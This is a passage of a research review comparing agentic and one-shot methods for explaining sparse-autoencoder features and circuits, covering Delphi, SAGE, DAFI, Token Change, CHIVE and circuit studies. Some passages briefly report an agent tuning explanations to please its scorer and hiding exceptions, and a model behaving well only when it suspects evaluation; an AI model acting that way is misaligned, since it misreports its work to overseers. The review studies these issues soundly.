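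Refinement raised DAFI's score by 9.3 points, and by more when DAFI started from worse evidence. In one experiment, DAFI started with no corpus texts, only the feature's activations on single vocabulary tokens placed after a start-of-text marker. Refinement then raised the score from 72.7% for the initial hypotheses to 88.5%, a gain of 15.8 points. An agent's experiments may therefore be most useful when there is no good set of activating examples to show the explainer. Both gains are probably somewhat inflated because DAFI selects its best round.

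### An agent that only matched Delphi

Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent during the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research, and described it on the forum LessWrong. They began by checking how often Delphi's one-shot explanations go wrong. They took the first 50 features of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b and compared Delphi's explanation of each with one that a person had written. A good explanation had to meet five criteria. It should cover most of the feature's activity, take no more than two short sentences, hold up in edge cases, have a clear boundary, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 explanations, or 38%, failed at least one of these:

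- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of a feature whose effect on the output would have explained it better.
- Two were wrong. One of them described "short substrings", when the feature was active on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One took 89 words over a pattern that the auditors described in 14.

Only nine of these 19 explanations, or 18% of the whole sample, were inaccurate about what activates the feature. This limits how far any agent could raise the average score for input-side accuracy. If an agent corrected all nine and each correction raised an explanation's score by 20 points, the average would rise by less than four points.

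The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that wrote Delphi's explanations. It could write test sentences, look at weaker activations, steer the feature and call Delphi's scorer as it worked. The agent did better on some features where Delphi had failed. For example, it correctly identified nouns related to television as what activated one feature, which Delphi had attributed to the preposition "on".

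Parkhamchuk and Payne then scored both methods on 27 features. They also asked interpretability experts to explain the same features, using Neuronpedia to try prompts and steer the model. The embedding score in the table measures the similarity between the explanation and each text, while detection and fuzzing use a judge.

| Score | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
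| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Average of the three | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Features won | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The post's summary gives the experts 58% against 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but 58% is only the experts' detection score, and their average was 67.6%. The agent and Delphi won 13 features each, so the difference of about two points in their averages is best read as a tie. Either the agent's experiments didn't improve its explanations, or they did and these scores didn't reflect the improvement.

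### A weak agent or an unsuitable score?

The agent showed many signs of weakness. It forgot earlier findings in long investigations and kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started again. In several runs, it reached a correct explanation partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. For one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times, trying to gain two points, without running another experiment. The agent also ran on Haiku 4.5, the small model in its family, whereas SAGE ran on GPT-5. A stronger model might have made better use of the same tools.

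The experts' results suggest that the problem is with the scores instead. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their explanation scored 59%.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also the judge, must have misapplied the experts' longer explanation, because a difference in accuracy can't account for that gap. If the test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, as Delphi's usually does, the scores imply that the judge's acceptance rate was 95 points higher for activating texts than for the others with Delphi's explanation, but only 18 points higher with the experts'. The experts' explanation includes "so far", so it covers every text that Delphi's covers, and a judge that applied both correctly would accept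 at least as many activating texts with the experts' explanation. It could also accept more non-activating texts if the feature doesn't respond to "thus far" and "to date", but about three-quarters of the non-activating texts would have to contain one of those phrases to account for the gap.

The experts did nearly as well as the others on the embedding score, which involves no judge. This fits the idea that the judge was the problem, although the embedding score may be too crude to tell explanations apart.

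Other low scores have different causes. The experts explained one feature as predicting a next token related to applications. Their explanation scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs, but it describes the feature's effect on the output, which detection doesn't test. They explained another feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. That explanation scored 30.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge must have accepted more of the non-activating texts than of the activating ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that this explanation held up in manual tests, but a reader who relied on it would probably have made the same mistakes as the judge.

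Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features may limit how high these scores can go, because many have no clean one-sentence description. They treat the experts' results as weak evidence for this. A ceiling doesn't explain those results well, because it would hold all good explanations to roughly the same score, and the experts scored 14 points below the agent. The automated methods hadn't reached a ceiling either, since a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both of them. It seems more likely that detection and fuzzing reward short, easily applied rules, and that the experts lost points for adding qualifications. It's unclear whether the experts' explanations were really better, since Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by the same five criteria that the experts were trying to meet.

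The two readings of the null result are also connected. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. The agent's scores correlated with Delphi's at 0.81 across the features. An agent with access to the scorer has little incentive to report an exception that its experiments reveal if mentioning the exception lowers its score.

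Like the Delphi-based agent, SAGE scored about the same as the one-shot method on existing texts. Both projects studied Gemma-2-2b, with SAEs of the same size from the same collection and at nearby layers. At layer 23, SAGE raised predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.67, though it doubled generative accuracy from 0.28 to 0.56. At layer 20, the Delphi-based agent's detection score was four points below the baseline. Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't report generative accuracy, so their agent may have had an advantage there that they didn't measure.

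### Near misses and counterexamples

An agent would get more credit for narrowing a broad explanation if the test texts were harder. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi used harder texts in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, where they argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. By testing with near-miss sentences, they found biases in existing methods. Liu and colleagues credit this work for the boundary test in their Input score.

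The same paper proposes dividing an explanation into separate components and refining it with an iterative, tree-based method. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that both the format and the tree-based method improve explanation quality. A one-shot explainer could also use the format, since it requires no tests or repeated revision. A comparison that gives the format only to the iterative method would therefore overstate the benefit of iteration. Separate components might also have helped the judge that failed to apply "so far", "thus far" and "to date".

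Two of the same researchers later used written inputs to test a whole class of labels, those that call a feature a "reasoning feature". Researchers often choose this label because the feature is much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But reasoning texts also contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so the label has the same weakness as one based on top activating examples. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity between the two kinds of text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activity of between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

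Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such failures. They model the subject model's activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in many reasoning texts, such as "wait". The random vector g stands for the many ways of phrasing the reasoning, and it is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. In this model, the SAE's sparsity penalty λ removes any entry smaller than λ/2. The more directions g is spread over, the smaller each entry becomes, and the more of them the penalty removes. The expected squared size of what is left is at most

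b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, the cue survives with an entry of 0.8. At most about 5% of the variation survives with 100 other directions, where u is 2, and less than 0.01% survives with 400, where u is 4. An SAE may therefore have a feature for "wait" and none for the reasoning around it. Ma and colleagues present this argument as a motivation for their experiments, since it assumes an ideal dictionary and leaves out how SAEs train. It fits SAGE's corrections, many of which replaced a topic with a particular word.

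For a selection of the candidate features that did not respond to inserted tokens, a language model proposed what each one might detect and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". Others were paraphrases of the reasoning texts that activated it most, but these left the feature inactive. No feature that Ma and colleagues analysed met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict because it requires that a change of tone or vocabulary not substantially alter the activation, so a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also fail.

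Much of this work did not need an agent. A script can run a fixed test on every feature by inserting the tokens that activate it most strongly into unrelated text. In most combinations, this was enough to cast doubt on about half or more of the labels. The language model's own hypotheses and counterexamples were needed only for the features whose labels passed this test.

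## Do agents produce more causal explanations?

The word "causal" covers two separate claims about a component, and an agent may have good evidence for only one. The input-side claim is that some property of the text makes the component active. Agents test this with counterfactual inputs, such as "I can't go" and "I won't go". The output-side claim is that the component's activity changes what the model writes. To test this, an agent intervenes on the component, changing its activity while keeping the text the same, so any difference in the output must come from that change.

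SAGE's experiments only test inputs, so they show what triggers a feature but not what effects the feature has. DAFI also intervenes on features, and its explanations of their effects on output score far higher than those of a one-shot method, though some of that gain may come from how DAFI scores its own explanations. Another agentic system, CHIVE, explains a model's behaviour by editing its prompts and does not examine components.

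### Triggers and effects

Replacing "can't" with "won't" in a prompt changes the activation of a "can't" feature and probably changes the model's next word too. But the feature may have had no effect on the model's output, because the edit also affects thousands of other components, any of which could have caused the change.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes this as the difference between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses. Its test for use works by swapping activations. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and put that value into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. Over many pairs of prompts (b, s), the score is

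accuracy = share of pairs for which the model, reading b with the neuron's value from s, gives the answer to s

The researchers applied both kinds of test to OpenAI's 2023 explanations. For the input test, they sampled 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the texts that matched an explanation activated its neuron, and only 50% of the texts that activated a neuron matched its explanation. For the output test, they used the explanations to choose which neurons to swap. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random.

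Neurons chosen directly by their measured activations on the relevant words did much better. So a neuron's activity can be some guide to its effect, at least across large groups, even though the written explanations were not. The groups had to contain hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

SAE features have a similar gap between input and output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and measure

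output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

Here p is the probability of whichever listed token the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed.

One layer-8 feature, which is active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

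The near-zero output score means that amplifying the "primary" feature doesn't promote its own tokens, but the feature may still have other effects. When it was amplified at medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. Arad and colleagues count this as no steering effect, but a teacher fits well with "school". A one-shot explainer that saw only activating texts would probably label this feature "the word 'primary'". That label would correctly describe what activates the feature, but anyone who used it to steer the model would expect the wrong words.

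More accurate input-side labels would not close this gap. Paulo and colleagues found that input-side scores had a weak negative correlation with their intervention score. To discover a feature's effects, an agent needs to intervene on the feature, not only write more test sentences. Even an agent that has a steering tool may neglect it.

### Token Change: a one-shot intervention

An intervention doesn't require an agent. Token Change, a method from Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, runs the same intervention on every feature and shows the explainer the results once. It takes 32 random text excerpts of 32 tokens each and runs the subject model on them twice, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value. For each token v in the vocabulary, it computes

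change(v) = average over all positions of [logit of v with the feature amplified − logit of v normally]

GPT-4o mini writes a description from the 20 tokens at each end of the resulting list. VocabProj, a variant that needs less compute, skips the intervention and uses the logit lens to identify the tokens that the feature's direction promotes.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary ones written from activating examples, for about 12,000 features and neurons in four models. In their output test, which doesn't reuse the token lists, they steer the model with the feature, and separately with each of two random features, as it continues a few open-ended prompts. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five texts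 that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first group has the higher average activation.

Descriptions from activating examples generally did better on the input test, and descriptions from output tokens did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. The same held for the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues selected from many candidates. Extra attempts improve whichever side, input or output, is used to select among them. Picking the best of those candidates by simulation gave the highest input scores of any method for those neurons, but the chosen descriptions were no better than the token-based ones at predicting effects.

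Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best overall. For example, one feature is active on text about competition in business, and amplifying it promotes the idea of war. Neither observation describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest that it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Evidence about a feature's effect on the output also helped to find text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features for which Neuronpedia had no activating text and built prompts from their output-side descriptions and tokens. These prompts activated 62% (491) of the features from the residual stream (the running state that passes between layers), but only 9.1% of those from the MLP layers, where the neurons are.

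A fixed intervention has limits. The best methods reached about 66% on the output test for residual-stream features and only 45% to 50% for MLP features. Token Change also amplifies each feature on random text, where it would usually be inactive. A feature that promotes "war" after "trade" may do something different in a recipe, so averaging over random excerpts could hide its usual effect.

### How DAFI repairs an explanation

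DAFI intervenes in texts that already activate the feature, by default at the token where the activation is highest. Liu and colleagues have it write three linked hypotheses for each feature. The input hypothesis describes what triggers the feature, the output hypothesis describes which words become more likely when the feature is amplified, and the functional hypothesis describes how the two are connected. For one feature, the input is trucks, the output is words such as "load" and "freight", and the functional hypothesis is that the feature links vehicles to their roles in transport.

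Each hypothesis has its own test. The input hypothesis has to pass on both activation coverage and boundary rejection, and the output hypothesis needs an Output score of 0.5. A language model rates the functional hypothesis from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass. DAFI then chooses a repair according to what failed:

- If texts that should activate the feature don't, it narrows the input hypothesis to the tokens that worked and writes new texts.
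- If near misses activate the feature, it adds exclusions and writes harder near misses.
- If the Output score is low, it looks at more of the affected tokens, intervenes on different prompts, or rewrites the output hypothesis.
- If the functional rating is low, it rewrites the functional hypothesis. When the evidence is too thin for that, it changes the context, position or strength of the intervention and tries again.

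DAFI reruns only the steps that the repair affects. It stops when all the tests pass, when it no longer makes progress, or after ten rounds. Across 250 features of Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 2.9 rounds, and the number of features that passed all the tests rose from 20 to 200.

One layer-18 feature failed every test at first because the hypotheses mixed the word "added" with words about supplements. After five rounds, DAFI had narrowed the description to words in several languages for adding something, including "append" and "bolt on", and had excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The feature's final Output score was 0.93.

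DAFI also saves successful repairs as written advice for later features. Liu and colleagues tested this on 50 features that had contributed no advice. The share that passed everything rose from 58% without saved advice to 92% with advice from 120 other features, and most of the gain came from the first 20 of those features.

The table gives average Output scores as percentages. The Token Change comparison covers 100 of the 250 features.

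| Layer | Token Change, 100 features | DAFI, same 100 features | DAFI before refinement, 250 features | DAFI after refinement, 250 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 63.7 | 23.0 | 68.2 |
| 6 | 27.0 | 65.1 | 31.3 | 71.4 |
| 12 | 19.4 | 61.7 | 27.6 | 66.4 |
| 18 | 35.5 | 69.6 | 33.8 | 71.9 |
| 24 | 46.1 | 73.3 | 46.8 | 69.7 |
| All | 27.8 | 66.7 | 32.5 | 69.5 |

DAFI's lead over Token Change, 66.7% against 27.8%, comes almost entirely from refinement. Before refinement, DAFI averaged 32.5%, and the two methods scored almost the same at layer 24. Intervening in activating texts may have helped a little at layer 0, where DAFI's first attempts scored about twice as high as Token Change.

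Liu and colleagues also gave the same pipeline to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with basic instructions and no repair rules. On 25 features, it averaged 54.8% with no budget limit. It averaged 35.0% when it could start a new round only if it had used fewer tokens than DAFI. Even with this limit, Claude Code used about four times as many tokens as DAFI, so most of these runs probably ended after one round. A single pass through the pipeline therefore seems to give about 30% to 35%, whichever agent runs it, and any score above that seems to come from repeated rounds.

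It is less clear what the repeated rounds improve. DAFI writes the output hypothesis from a list of promoted and suppressed tokens, and the Output score appears to use the same list. A hypothesis can therefore score higher by fitting those tokens more closely, without predicting anything new. DAFI can also switch to other prompts or another intervention strength when the score is low. If the new tokens are easier to summarise, the score rises even though the hypothesis explains the feature no better. Token Change has neither of these advantages. DAFI also keeps its best round.

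As on the input side, a fairer test would freeze both descriptions first, then amplify the feature in activating texts that neither method had seen. The judge from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test could also try to match each description to steered text. Some of DAFI's 37-point gain would probably remain, since it seems too large to come entirely from wording and convenient prompts, but nobody has measured how much.

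Liu and colleagues ran one test that doesn't depend on the Output score. They used AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that pairs concepts with SAE features and grades the steered text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. For 500 such pairs, a language model used DAFI's explanations and scores to predict which features would steer well, and these predictions were used to filter the pairs. Averaged across different numbers of pairs kept, steering scores were 23% higher than without the filter.

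They were also 30.5% higher than with Arad and colleagues' output score as the filter, which implies the output score did slightly worse than no filter. Arad and colleagues reported the opposite for the larger Gemma-2-9B, where filtering raised the average score at layer 20 from 0.293 to 0.546. The two experiments used different judges, instructions and rules for choosing the steering strength, so their results don't directly contradict each other. DAFI's result suggests its interventions revealed something useful about the features' effects. But the language model was given DAFI's scores as well as its explanations, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement.

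### Features whose inputs and outputs differ in meaning

DAFI's explanations also show how often an input-side label would mislead someone about a feature's effect. Of the 250 features, 215 had input and output hypotheses that both passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these into three groups:

| Relation | Share of 215 features | Input | Promoted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: same concept on both sides | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
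| Shift: different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

So 70.7% did not mean the same thing at input and output. A user who amplified the tourism feature to get more text about tourism would get resort names, which might be close enough. A user who amplified the "progress" feature to get more text about progress would get British English instead.

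The exact percentage depends on how broadly one reads "the same concept". For example, Liu and colleagues count a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" as a shift, but another reader could easily say both involve the same concept. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In a separate check on 40 features, two of the researchers independently labelled the relations and agreed on only 70%.

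Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features and got a somewhat different split. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In the remaining 46%, the output description was a more general version of the input description or added another aspect of the feature. Still, both studies found that one label could describe both the input and output sides for fewer than half of the features.

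The functional hypothesis has weaker support than the other two. A language model decides whether it passes, and a second model agreed with the first on 80% of these decisions. The two authors agreed with the first model on 95% and 92.5% of the features they rated, but they were rating how plausible the explanation was, which is a poor test of causation. The "progress" feature's trigger and effect both passed their tests, and it fails only because nobody can see why they belong together. A plausible explanation linking tourism to resorts gets a high rating even if the model normally names resorts through some other mechanism.

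DAFI's interventions can't rule that out, because they amplify the feature, while the functional hypothesis is about what the feature does at its ordinary strength. An agent could test the hypothesis by switching the feature off while the model reads about tourism. It could also copy the feature's activation from a tourism text into a matched text about something else, as in the test with the years. If the feature connects tourism to resorts, the first change should make resort names less likely and the second should make them more likely.

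### CHIVE: counterfactual edits to prompts

An agent can also test whether a property of the prompt causes a certain response, without identifying which component is responsible. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE to do this. CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, samples 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

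In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a script to explain with a function, randomNum, whose parameters were "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The error reappeared with "upper" and "lower" but not with "multiplier" and "offset". The arithmetic was the same throughout, so the names must have caused the mistake.

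An investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations, from which Karvonen and colleagues drew 4,433 claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by 15 or less. They then removed claims with vague causes, claims that a second agent couldn't reproduce, and claims whose edits changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims, about half of them true.

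These claims give a rough measure of what the experiments add to reading alone. Claude Opus 4.8, a very strong model, read the original conversation and a description of each edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour without running any experiments itself. It was right about 73% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 74% of those that didn't. The false claims were difficult to spot because they came from hypotheses that the investigating agent had considered worth testing.

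Even with experiments, CHIVE's written explanations can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes, and they use only the measured results as ground truth. In the randomNum case, the experiments show that the names matter, but not what happens inside Gemma when it processes them.

### Do interpretability tools help to predict the effects of edits?

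Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read the subject model's activations improve these predictions. Opus could make up to five calls to one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations in a passage. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation at each chosen token in a few sentences. The SAE tool lists the most active features at each token, with their existing Neuronpedia labels. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors.

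The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

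No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, and with more or fewer tool calls. Having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight made no difference either.

The tools improved some answers and made others worse. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. Opus suspected this from the conversation alone. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

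The tools mostly failed because they described what was present but not what caused what. The researchers searched the autoencoder's descriptions for any statement that the edited factor caused the behaviour, and found one for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could already read in the conversation. SAE labels have the same limitation. Even a perfect input-side label for a feature shows only that "max" and "min" are in the prompt, which the predictor can already see, and not whether they led to the wrong answer.

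Output-side explanations from an agent such as DAFI might do better, but the SAE tool used existing labels, and nobody has repeated the test with improved ones. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene might approximate the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. Their negative result is therefore about reading activations and isn't evidence against interventions.

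The team's summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, recommends treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive. It acknowledges that the test favours methods that work from the prompt, because every behaviour in it has a cause that someone can edit. One of the researchers argues in the summary that the tools are more likely to help where a clean edit is hard to make. For example, a model may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being evaluated, and a realistic version of the same situation, in which the model could do serious harm, would be very difficult to stage.

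Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of some behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. If good hypotheses are that easy to get, an agent adds most by testing them.

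Researchers can also train other models on the results of such tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both came close to Opus on new investigations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a later project, reused the pipeline by running CHIVE on Qwen3.6-27B to produce training data. Training on CHIVE's written explanations worked less well. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they described the effects of specific edits confidently but often wrongly.

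## Does choosing its own experiments help an agent explain circuits?

SAGE outperformed the one-shot system it was compared with, but it also had more evidence, so the result doesn't show whether choosing its own experiments helped. Haklay and colleagues came closer to testing that. They used Claude Opus 4.1 as the explainer in both an agent and a one-shot system. Both received results from the same three kinds of experiment, but only the agent chose its own experiments. The two systems did about equally well when their explanations were compared with ones published by human experts.

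The agent also worked in several rounds, so it could collect more evidence and revise its first answer. Both should have helped, which makes the tie more surprising.

### Circuits and three tools for studying them

A circuit is the part of a model that carries out a particular task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the smallest set of components and connections that is faithful, meaning the model still behaves the same way when researchers corrupt everything outside that set.

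The best-known circuit handles indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this ability to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") then steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

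The agent's run on head 9 in layer 9 (head 9.9), one of the name movers, shows what each tool contributes. In a sentence where Kenneth gives something to Ryan, the attention pattern showed that the head put 0.87 of its attention on "Ryan". Under the logit lens, the head's output favoured the attended name, often with a probability above 0.9. Activation patching lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The first two tools show which name the head attends to and what it outputs, and patching shows that the model uses that output.

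### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues took six circuits that experts had already explained.

| Task | Subject model | Example | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | "…John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | 18 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | same | 14 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 Small | "…from the year 1732 to the year 17" → above 32 | 12 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | "Chief Executive Officer", "CE" → "O" | 8 |
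| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | "What color is the pencil?" → "blue" | 27 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | "Box F contains the" → "apple" | 61 |

The first row has 18 heads instead of 26 because the list that Haklay and colleagues used leaves out the backup name movers, which take over only when researchers disable the regular ones.

Each system described every component and then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the experts' accounts, and a second score measured how closely the groups matched the published ones.

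Haklay and colleagues give three reasons to distrust this kind of comparison. The experts' accounts may be incomplete, the scores don't measure how a system reached its answer, and the explainer may have been trained on the published findings. All three are real problems, but some explain the tie better than others.

### Faults in the answer key

In the Pythia-160M circuit, the experts labelled one head a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the head's highest attention in only 42% of cases. The label isn't necessarily wrong, because Tigges and colleagues, who described the circuit, included a head if it scored above 10% on a test for its role and the model did worse without it. A head can meet both conditions and still do something else most of the time, but an explainer that described this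 other behaviour would lose marks.

The entity-tracking circuit has more doubtful labels. Experts describe 40 of its heads as value fetchers, which attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts, and only 12 gave the correct object their highest attention more than half the time. Head 24.5 did so 17% of the time, compared with 14% for picking one of seven boxes at random. The logit lens on its output favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases. The experts' published account also lists head 11.23 under three of its four groups, so it is unclear which description of that head should count as correct.

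These faults would shrink an agent's lead but probably not remove it. Suppose the published role is wrong for 20% of heads, and that the agent describes 90% of heads correctly and the one-shot system 70%. If neither system gets credit where the published role is wrong, they score 72% and 56%, so the lead falls from 20 points to 16. The lead would disappear only if nearly all of it came from heads that the experts got wrong. Experiments may well be most useful on those heads, because the obvious reading fails there. To find out, someone would have to test which system was right on the heads where they disagreed.

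### What the agent did with its extra rounds

Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to test and refine hypotheses as a key advantage and point out that comparing final answers can't give credit for it. The run on head 9.9 gives mixed support for this view.

The agent started with standard attention and logit-lens results for the head. Before choosing any experiments, it hypothesized that the head finds the person who isn't giving and promotes that name as the recipient, which was already close to the experts' account. The agent then tried verbs other than "give", reversed the order of the names, added a third person, and replaced the people with companies and celestial bodies. It concluded that the head works only for human names and prefers the first-mentioned candidate when there are several. The published description contains neither detail, so the agent could not earn extra credit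 for them.

But the extra rounds also seem to have made the explanation less accurate in one respect than the first hypothesis. The agent concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a particular name, because patching hadn't transferred specific names. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. When they simulated each name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time. The agent's own logit-lens results also showed the head promoting specific names.

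To be useful, a process score therefore has to check whether the experiments support the conclusion, not just reward the agent for running more of them. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that checks interpretability research this way by rerunning the code as well as reading the report. On 30 projects, it agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. A check like this might have caught the mistake about head 9.9, but it wouldn't show that a well-run investigation produces a better explanation than a single pass over good evidence.

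### Memorised circuits

If Claude can already describe what each head does from memory, experiments add little, whoever chooses them. Haklay and colleagues tested whether it could by asking it to describe the indirect-object circuit without web access or experiments. Its answer placed 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups, with the correct layer and head numbers. It left out the two negative name movers, which lower the probability of the names they attend to, and wrongly added two entries to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, could also describe the circuit from memory, but less accurately. It credited the discovery to Anthropic, although most of the researchers worked at Redwood Research.

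Claude's knowledge of the published account was easy to miss in the explanations. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the experts' terms, although the one-shot description of head 9.9 called it a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly, even though Claude could nearly recite it. Bai and colleagues warn of the same risk whenever an agent replicates a known result.

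Memory is a less convincing explanation for the other circuits. Claude said every time that it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, and it declined to name any heads. But from a single example, it guessed a broadly correct method in which early heads link each object to its box, and later heads find the right box and copy its contents. Simple tasks like these have only a few plausible solutions, so a strong model can guess many heads' roles from the prompt and each head's position in the network. This would help both systems and leave less for experiments to discover.

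### The noise test

Haklay and colleagues also tried to measure how much Claude relied on the experiments. They randomly shuffled the numbers in each result from the indirect-object circuit, then mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α ranges from 0, where the results are real, to 1, where they are meaningless. The researchers ran both systems at seven noise levels, three times each. Accuracy barely changed up to about α = 0.7, then dropped substantially for both systems.

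The drop shows that Claude wasn't simply ignoring the results and reciting the paper, because then its accuracy would have stayed roughly the same at every noise level.

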